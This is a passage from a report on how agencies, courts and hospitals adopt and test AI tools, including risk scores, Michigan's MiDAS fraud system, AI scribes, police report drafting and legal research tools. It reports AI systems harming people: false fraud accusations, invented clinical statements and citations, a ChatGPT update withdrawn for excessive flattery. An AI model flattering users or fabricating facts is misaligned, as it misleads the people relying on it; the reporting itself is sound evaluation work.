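If a score had a PPV of 61% and a sensitivity of 65% for both groups, the rearrest rates in the table mean its false positive rate would still be 43% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. McConvey and colleagues cite a related proof that no score can meet three common standards of fairness at once when groups have different base rates. A buyer therefore has to decide which errors matter most before judging whether a score has passed.

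The base rates are also uncertain. Matias Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had kept some rearrested people it should have excluded, which raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this lowers the predictive values but hardly changes the false positive rates. Rearrest is also only a proxy for reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score can predict rearrest accurately but overstate how often Black people commit crimes.

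### MiDAS and the 93% figure

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than the courts by letting software determine on its own that people had committed fraud. The agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 under a $47 million contract with Fast Enterprises. By 2015, MiDAS had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, according to *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026).

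A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so that someone who lost a job halfway through appeared to have been working while claiming benefits. It then sent a questionnaire and treated failure to reply in time as grounds for finding fraud, even though some people never saw the questions.

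The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 fraud findings made without human involvement. A fuller review of 40,195 such findings showed that about 85% of them, more than 34,000, were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong.

The 93% is the share of accusations that were false, so the positive predictive value was 7%. Kim and Kesari call the 93% a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of honest claimants a system accuses. The two shares can be very different. If three claimants in 1,000 were committing fraud, a system that caught half of them and accused only 2% of honest claimants would also be wrong in 93% of its accusations.

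The contract had no meaningful terms on bias testing, algorithmic transparency or independent audits of performance. Kim and Kesari write that the same is true of the $78 million agreement with Deloitte for the system that replaced MiDAS in 2022. Such terms would have helped, but the agency could have checked its own accusations without the vendor's permission. Because 85% of them were wrong, a careful review of 20 would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

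### What a buyer can inspect

An agency can often measure a tool's results but not find out what caused them. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the recruitment service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. Its analysts use TalentClue, a commercial platform, to search for job seekers and shortlist them for employers. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how the platform matched and ranked people, how it weighted each factor, or whether the vendor had tested it for fairness.

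The agency had about 497,000 records pairing candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

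Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the platform, the analysts or the pool of candidates was responsible. This was partly because of the vendor's secrecy, but the agency could have fixed much of the problem itself. Analysts had not recorded their search terms, their reasons for choosing candidates or their use of filters such as sex and age, and nobody had kept a list of the people each search left out.

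Colleges that buy dropout predictions are in a similar position. According to McConvey and colleagues, a college typically controls the data it supplies, the threshold, and what its advisers do with the scores. The vendor chooses the factors, the training data and the definition of success. The researchers built a model to imitate a purchased one, and defined success as completing a programme within the permitted time. Students who transferred to another college therefore counted as failures, as did those who left because they ran out of money.

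That model had a high AUC of 0.86, but it predicted success for 67% of the students over 35 who went on to fail by this definition, compared with 43% of those under 25. A college can calculate such figures from its own records without access to the model's inner workings.

The calculation becomes less reliable once staff start acting on the scores. The college had no record of which students had received help, so if an adviser successfully helped a student whom the model had correctly flagged, the flag would look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals can have the opposite problem. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that researchers later use to identify sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. A silent trial avoids both problems because staff do not see the scores.

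## How language-model tools were adopted before they were evaluated

A hospital can test a sepsis score by having a computer compare the tool's predictions with whether each patient developed sepsis, across thousands of stays. Tools built on large language models produce text, such as medical notes, police reports and legal memos, and no later event shows whether that text was right. Somebody has to read it and compare it with what was said, or with the law.

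### Why text is harder to check than a score

A medical note can contain dozens of statements, any of which may be wrong. Two good doctors would also write different notes about the same visit, so a tester comparing a draft with a reference note has to decide which differences matter.

The hallucination rate reported for an AI scribe depends heavily on what researchers count. *Beyond human ears* discusses studies in which AI scribes had hallucination rates of about 1% to 3%. Some researchers count only false statements the software made up, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. The rate also depends on whether they count statements or notes. If a scribe invented one statement in 100, independently of the others, about 26% of notes with 30 statements would contain at least one invention. A vendor counting statements could honestly report a rate of 1% for the same product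 that a hospital counting notes reports at 26%.

Hospitals also use language models for many tasks. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) surveyed eight uses in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. For each use, the last column below gives an example of an error that a test would need to catch.

| Use | Share of US hospitals, 2025 | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
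| Drafting notes from a recorded visit | 73% | A drug the doctor did not prescribe |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% | A code for a procedure nobody performed |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% | Reassurance about an urgent symptom |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% | A missing change of medication |
| Summarising records for the next nurse | 33% | A missing allergy |
| Answering patients through a chatbot | 32% | The wrong preparation for a test |
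| Requesting insurers' approval | 30% | A symptom that is not in the record |
| Summarising records when a patient transfers | 26% | An old diagnosis given as current |

A hospital that tested the first of these would know little about the others, even if the same model did all eight. The vendor can also replace the model without a new purchase, so nothing prompts the buyer to test again.

### What the hospital surveys found

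*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used survey answers from 2,174 hospitals, collected between April and September 2024. It counted only generative AI that worked inside a hospital's electronic records system. Weighted to represent all US hospitals, the answers showed that 31.5% were using such AI and another 24.7% planned to within a year.

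The researchers had no data on whether hospitals had tested these tools, but they did know whether hospitals had evaluated most or all of their predictive models, such as sepsis scores, on local data. The survey covered accuracy checks, bias checks and monitoring after deployment. The table covers hospitals that used predictive models.

| Evaluation practices | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
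|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

In the survey, hospitals with none of the three evaluation practices were the least likely to have adopted generative AI. But among hospitals that were using it or planned to within a year, about 78% of those with one practice had already started, compared with 50% of those with all three. Adjusting for size, ownership, records vendor and other characteristics reduced the gap to 12.1 percentage points.

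A survey taken at one time can't show what caused this gap. Everson and colleagues suggest that some hospitals that evaluate thoroughly are more cautious and want stronger evidence before they adopt. Hospitals that rely on their records vendor may also get new features earlier and do less testing. Forty-nine percent of Epic's customers were already using generative AI, compared with 16% of Oracle's. The adjustment accounts for vendor, but not for factors the survey didn't measure, such as how hard doctors were pushing for a scribe.

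Some hospitals' answers may also reflect a single decision by their chain. In the survey, 6.5% of for-profit hospitals were using generative AI, but 51% planned to within a year. If a few large chains made that plan for all their hospitals, the survey counted each decision many times. Researchers could learn more about cause and effect if they knew when each hospital began testing and when it adopted. It would help even more if some hospitals had started testing for a reason unrelated to adoption, such as a new state rule.

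In the 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, Richwine and colleagues found that 77% used generative AI. They describe this as more than double the 2024 rate, but only the 2025 figure includes tools outside the records system. Without those tools, the 2025 rate is 61%, almost double the 31.5% in 2024 and slightly above the 56% that were using generative AI or planning to that year.

Generative AI has also reached hospitals that are likely to have few people to test it. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI than similar hospitals without that status, but there was no statistically significant difference for generative AI. Richwine and colleagues think this is partly because hospitals see uses such as note-taking as lower-risk, and partly because the tools depend less on well-organised data. Neither paper reports how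 many hospitals had tested their generative tools, so the surveys can't show how much time usually passes between adoption and validation.

### How much time AI scribes save

Note-taking drove much of this growth. By June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic's records software belonged to a health system that had adopted an AI scribe or was installing one (Yang and Graetz, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, 2026). In a 2026 survey of executives at 120 health systems, 68% reported using AI for notes (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 2026).

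Early evidence on digital scribes was limited. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* screened 1,450 studies dated up to 2024 and found only six about real-world use, which rarely examined errors. In the largest, which covered 3,442 physicians, scribe users cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, but non-users also cut theirs, from 5.0 to 4.7. The scribe therefore seems to account for only about 12 of the 30 seconds users saved per visit.

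Randomised trials deal with this problem by assigning the tool at random. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while users of Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. A second trial, described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, gave 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin the Abridge scribe, which reduced their documentation time by about 22 minutes a day.

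The table compares these results with those of less controlled studies.

| Study | How researchers made the comparison | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care simulation | Simulated visits with and without a scribe | From 36% to 11% of the visit |
| Stanford emergency department | Visits where doctors chose to use a scribe against other visits | 28% less per visit |
| Five US institutions | 1,809 adopters against other clinicians | 16 minutes less per 8 scheduled hours |
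| Wisconsin, Abridge | Random order of access | 22 minutes less per day |
| UCLA, Nabla | Random assignment | 9.5% less |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | Random assignment | No significant change |

The first three rows come from *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, the last of which is the source for the five institutions.

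These results may conflict less than they appear to. The UCLA doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, but the trial compared all their notes with the control group's. If the whole saving came from those visits, and they were otherwise typical, Nabla cut note-writing time in them by about 32%, close to the Stanford figure. The 9.5% saving across all notes is more relevant to a hospital that pays for a licence for every doctor.

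Doctors' estimates of the time AI scribes save can be much higher than the savings measured from software logs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or about 68 minutes in a five-day week. Most of the doctors surveyed said they were saving hours a week on records work outside clinic hours. The two figures measure different things, but a hospital that relied only on the survey would probably expect too much. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 scribe users in Chicago with 478 similar clinicians. The users spent less time on notes, but their after-hours documentation and number of visits did not change. A hospital that bought a scribe to see more patients might be disappointed.

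The tools still seem to help doctors in other ways. Doctors who used either scribe at UCLA had better scores for burnout and workload than the control group, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. The Wisconsin trial also found less exhaustion. One of the researchers on the five-institution study said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the minutes saved were unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. Another reason may be that doctors prefer talking to patients without typing.

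Many hospitals did not wait for any of these trials. In a survey that closed in September 2024, 31.5% of hospitals reported using generative AI, and the UCLA trial didn't begin until that November. The University of Wisconsin bought its licences for clinical use regardless of the trial, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. But it could not give the scribe to everyone at once, so the researchers randomised the order in which participants received it and used those still waiting as the control group. Other buyers that introduce a tool in stages could do the same without delaying the rollout.

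### How often the notes are wrong

UC Davis Health, a California hospital system, checked an AI scribe's notes before deploying it widely. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked the doctors to score each error from 0 to 5 by how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The last column of the table counts scores of 4 and 5.

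| Type of error | Share of drafts | Share with a potentially serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Something important missing | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Something invented | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Any of these | 32% | 5.3% |

One draft wrongly said the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. Omissions were more common than inventions but less often serious (11% against 22%), though the numbers are small. If the 5.3% rate held for the whole pilot, about 400 drafts contained a potentially serious error before doctors corrected them.

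Taylor and colleagues considered the notes generally good, and the hospital system moved towards wider use. Their study was a useful local validation, and it gave the hospital specific errors to warn its doctors about. But the doctors rated notes from their own visits, usually from memory a few hours later, so they could easily have missed an omission if they had forgotten the same detail.

Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration played recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters then scored the resulting notes without knowing their source, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. For a patient with back pain, they scored 43.8 out of 50, compared with 20.3 for the AI notes. The gap was smaller in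 other cases, with scores such as 42.2 to 34.8 and 38.4 to 32.8, as reported in epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

Background noise and medical masks made the difference larger. The Hospitalist reports that contract terms prevented the researchers from interpreting results for specific vendors. The study also tested unedited drafts, so it does not show whether doctors catch the errors.

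Another evaluation supported the tool it tested. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same outpatient appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. A higher total score can therefore hide lower accuracy, which matters most.

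Differences in the products, the recordings or the human notes may explain why the two studies disagree. In the veterans' study, clinicians wrote notes for an experiment, while the outpatient study used notes from ordinary practice, when doctors have less time. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe needs to know how the scribe's notes compare with those its doctors write on a normal day.

Some officials have dismissed test errors because they did not happen in real appointments. After the Auditor General of Ontario reported the scribes' errors in the province's procurement test, the responsible minister stressed that this was a review stage and "not actually in operational use with doctors", as quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The errors did occur in testing, but the province ran the test to learn how the products would perform for doctors,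 and it then approved them.

### Police reports written from body-camera audio

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to draft the report. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it. By that August, according to the Associated Press, police in Lafayette, Indiana, were using it for any kind of case, while police in Oklahoma City used it only for minor incidents that didn't lead to an arrest.

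Axon said at launch that agencies trying the product were saving about an hour of paperwork per officer per day. It also cited a blind comparison in which 24 experts rated AI-assisted reports at least as highly as reports officers wrote without AI. That is better evidence than many vendors offer, but Axon ran the comparison itself.

*No Man's Hand*, by Adams, Barter and colleagues, came out later in 2024 and was apparently the first independent study. It describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, that compared 755 reports written with and without AI. The tool made no significant difference to how long the reports took. A further analysis of 6,084 reports from a full year gave the same result. The validation gap for time savings was therefore only months, but the trial did not measure the reports' accuracy.

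Accuracy matters more in police reports than in most office work because prosecutors use them to decide on charges and defence lawyers use them to question officers. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. The office mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene.

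Draft One's design also made later checks difficult. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One Is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that the software did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had explained that storing drafts would create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Without the draft, nobody can tell whether the software or the officer introduced an error, or count how many of the software's errors the officer corrected. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

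### Legal research tools

Law firms could buy AI research tools from the two main legal publishers by the end of 2023. LexisNexis released Lexis+ AI to US customers in October and promoted its linked legal citations as "hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters added a similar tool to its Westlaw service in November. Both tools search a legal database and give the results to a language model, which should make the model less likely to invent a case.

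The first independent test appeared in May 2024, about seven months after Lexis+ AI went on sale. Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked the tools just over 200 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or if the source it cited did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and the Westlaw tool in about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. Searching a database reduced hallucinations, but not enough to support the marketing claims.

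Thomson Reuters did not let the researchers use the Westlaw tool for the first version of their paper, so they tested another of its products. It gave them access after the paper came out. The company replied that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. The researchers had deliberately included hard questions and some based on false premises, such as asking why a judge dissented in a case where she had not, so their results don't measure the error rate in ordinary legal work. But lawyers do sometimes start from a wrong assumption, and a tool that agrees with them could lead to expensive mistakes.

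Schwarcz and colleagues reported more favourable results from a later experiment in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal research tool, with a general-purpose OpenAI model, or without AI. Both tools raised productivity substantially on most tasks. Students who used Vincent AI made about as many hallucination errors as those without AI, while those who used the general-purpose model made more. A firm would still need to check its own lawyers' work, but the study gives it a good reason to try such a tool.

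### When the vendor changes the model

Each of these results describes a product at one point in time. The vendor of a scribe or research tool can later switch language models or rewrite the model's standing instructions without changing the product's name or contract. If the vendor builds on another company's model, that company can change the model too. An update is silent if the buyer doesn't hear about it.

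*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the results showed a change in the model's behavior, not a loss of ability. They had a good point about the model, but the change would still have caused a problem for a company whose software relied on the old format.

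Developers can also miss such changes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The company said its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt something was off.

Most updates probably make products better, and some buyers argue that old test results therefore underrate today's tools. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that participants in its discussion of the Ontario audit noted that the findings applied only to tools in use up to summer 2025. That caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to good results. UC Davis finished its pilot in August 2024, and the paper came out 20 months later. A hospital that buys the same scribe now can learn from the method, but it shouldn't assume the 5.3% rate still holds.

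Repeating a test after every update takes a lot of reading. A hospital would need to check about 435 notes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had raised the rate of serious errors from 5% to 10%. It would also have to know when the version changed. Some model providers let software developers keep using a fixed version for a while, but a hospital that buys a finished scribe may not have that option unless its contract provides it.

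How much doctors edit the drafts is a warning sign that is easier to track, because the software can record it automatically. In the UC Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the drafts untouched. A sudden shift in those figures could be a sign of an unannounced update. But if doctors start editing less, the notes may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them carefully, and the hospital would have to check a sample to find out which.

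## Human review as a substitute for testing

Buyers rely heavily on human review to catch an AI tool's errors. When asked whether anyone tested the tool, they often answer that a person checks its output. A wrong drug name in a drafted note, for example, does no harm if the doctor notices it before signing. OntarioMD told doctors to review every AI-written note, and police policies describe facial recognition matches as leads for an officer to follow up. But errors can remain after people are involved. Michigan's staff played some part in some of the MiDAS fraud findings, and 44% of those findings were still wrong.

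### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to check an output against something else. Even without AI, they can have very little, as at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When someone ignores a lawsuit over a debt, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment, and court lawyers check the request against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that these lawyers spend four minutes on each case, although the files average 55 pages. Research assistants who applied a detailed checklist to such files took 14 minutes. The court gets up to 30,000 requests a year, which would take 2,000 hours to review at four minutes each and about 7,000 hours at 14 minutes each.

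Buyers usually adopt AI to save time, but careful review uses up some of the time saved. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care message conversations found that AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

Reviewers also need information that did not come from the tool. A doctor remembers the visit and a lawyer can look up a cited case, but a benefits officer who sees only a fraud score has nothing to compare it with. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. Checking the tool's output does little to catch omissions. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine, so clinicians had no alert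 to review in those cases.

Reviewers also need skill, and buyers can't assume they have it. Few of the FBI employees with access to one face-search service had completed facial recognition training. Skilled reviewers still need the authority to overrule the tool, and in practice overruling it must be easy. A reviewer who is allowed to disagree with a score might have to justify every disagreement, while agreeing takes one click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

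### How many errors get through

Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 500 errors. If reviewers catch 60% of those, they correct 300 and let 200 pass:

errors that pass = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The buyer sees only the 300 corrections, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes in a general version of this calculation. Very different combinations of tool and reviewer would produce the same 300.

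| Tool's error rate | Reviewers' catch rate | Corrections the buyer sees | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 75% | 300 | 100 |
| 5% | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 10% | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| 20% | 15% | 300 | 1,700 |

A buyer that counts corrections therefore can't tell whether 100 errors passed or 1,700. To find out, it has to measure the error rate or the catch rate on cases with independently established answers. Human review can't replace testing, because the buyer needs a test to show that the review works.

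One way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. All the reviewers missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different errors, but a test that plants only false statements could make reviewers look better than they are.

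Reviewers can also make correct outputs wrong. The tool in the example gets 9,500 cases right. If reviewers wrongly change more than about 3.2% of those, they add more errors than the 300 they remove.

How carefully a reviewer should check depends on the error rate. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), where each missed error meant ten lost hours, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The reviewers in that experiment were AI models, and the researchers told them the rate, but a doctor checking a scribe's notes usually doesn't know the scribe's error rate.

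### How often professionals catch wrong advice

Buyers usually don't measure how often human reviewers catch an AI tool's errors. Experimenters can, because they know the right answers. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

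Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected ones by about 28 points.

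That trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice leaves doctors worse off than no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. In cases the AI got wrong, they chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its prediction and 50% of the time after seeing it.

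Hiding predictions that were wrong only partly helped clinicians in a study by Jabbour and colleagues. The researchers hid a model's wrong predictions from some clinicians and told them that the model was deferring to them. Accuracy rose only to 55%. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level, but clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a tool in real use would have to rely on an estimate of which ones were wrong.

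How a tool presents its advice can matter as much as who reads it. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
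|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 gave it as a ranked list, even though that format resembles the way doctors learn to think. Step-by-step reasoning worked best, raising accuracy 12.2 percentage points above that of radiologists without AI. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only 23 to 30 people and GPT-4 was wrong in only a few of the 20 cases.

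GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups it advised. One reason is that even the radiologists who saw its reasoning overruled 6% to 9% of its correct diagnoses. If the reviewers in the worked example overruled 6% of correct outputs, they would introduce 570 errors while fixing 300. This problem gets worse as tools improve, because there are more correct outputs to overrule and fewer errors to fix.

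People reviewing AI advice can err by rejecting correct advice as well as by following wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public did so in 9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. These percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, so they don't show how often people failed to catch wrong advice when they received it. In the 560 AI-assisted assessments in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts switched to the AI's side of a key threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

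### Where review worked

Some researchers have found little sign that professionals defer too much to AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-deference and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did something close to their real work, the evidence of over-deference was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics where doctors with the chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. The doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot, though this doesn't show that they would have caught its errors.

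These results are a good reason not to apply the mammogram figures directly to a hospital. Experimenters also plant far more errors than a buyer would hope to see, and a written case has none of the consequences of a real one. But the clinicians and radiologists in the two larger medical experiments were experts doing familiar work, so inexperience with the task can't be the whole explanation.

The Los Angeles court project is the clearest example of review that worked. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that reads a case file and recommends whether each of seven legal requirements is met. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave half of them access to the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements,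 they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although that difference was not statistically significant.

The students had advantages that many reviewers lack. Each recommendation came with a quotation or table from the filings, so the students could check a date without searching through 55 pages. The questions had definite answers, and the students had up to ten minutes per case, compared with four at the court. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research finding that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task unaided. The assistant helped less where a quotation could not answer the question. To confirm who owned a debt, students had to reason through a series of sales, and they caught only half of the six defective cases with or without the assistant.

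Another approach is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This also reduces over-reliance, but it uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. It may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early, but hardly helped once the doctors had formed a view.

### When there are too few reviewers

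Some agencies no longer have the staff for human review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". The department's staff had fallen from 110,384 to 90,078 by mid-June 2025, according to inspector general figures in *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed* (Clayton, 2025).

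Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let them run alone only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous network monitoring. These sensible security measures could stop an agent from opening files it shouldn't read, but they wouldn't reveal that it had misread a farmer's application.

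Officials from other agencies at the same conference described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection still wanted humans in the loop, and argued that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building a shared system for applying its data and spending policies to AI tools. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers how they should and shouldn't use AI. The Library of Congress runs supported experiments but gets more proposals than it can handle. Of these measures, only the monitoring and the experiments could show how often a tool is wrong, and only if someone checks its answers against the correct ones.

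Rojas's candour has some merit, because review that exists only on paper can be worse than none if it reassures everyone. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions gave them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

An agency that can't review every output can still review a sample properly. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 outputs in the example would take about 1,670 hours. Reviewing 400 chosen at random would take 67 hours and let the agency estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. Sampling would not help the people affected by errors in the other 9,600, so it suits decisions that the agency can reverse.

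### How errors come to light

If reviewers miss an error, the person affected can complain only if they know about the decision and can tell that it is wrong. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases in the Los Angeles court. Worledge and colleagues audited a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 on the audited requirements. Those were failures of ordinary human review, but defendants would be just as unlikely to contest an AI tool's errors.

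Lawsuits require someone who has suffered serious harm, knows or suspects the cause, and can find a lawyer. One wrongful arrest after a facial recognition search took almost five years to become public. A lawsuit can force a buyer to hand over documents, but the case usually concerns what happened to one person, not how often the tool fails.

Journalists can look for a pattern across many cases if they can get the records. An unnamed source gave BuzzFeed News data showing which agencies had used Clearview. ProPublica published its comparison of COMPAS errors by race eight years after Broward County adopted the scores.

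Outside researchers also need records and a reliable way to establish the right answers, and then they have to publish. The first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model appeared three years after the model's release. The Los Angeles audit covered cases filed in 2023 and 2024 and came out in 2026, but reading the cases took only roughly 130 hours. Three people checked each of the 188 cases, spending about 14 minutes on each check. A buyer that already holds its own records could do that much reading in a few weeks.

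## How frontier models reach buyers

Even a few weeks of checking can seem slow to buyers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense told its AI office to enable deployment of the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Unlike a sepsis score, which does one job and usually comes from one vendor, a frontier model can do thousands of jobs and may reach the buyer through several companies, each of which tests something different.

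### From the developer to the buyer's staff

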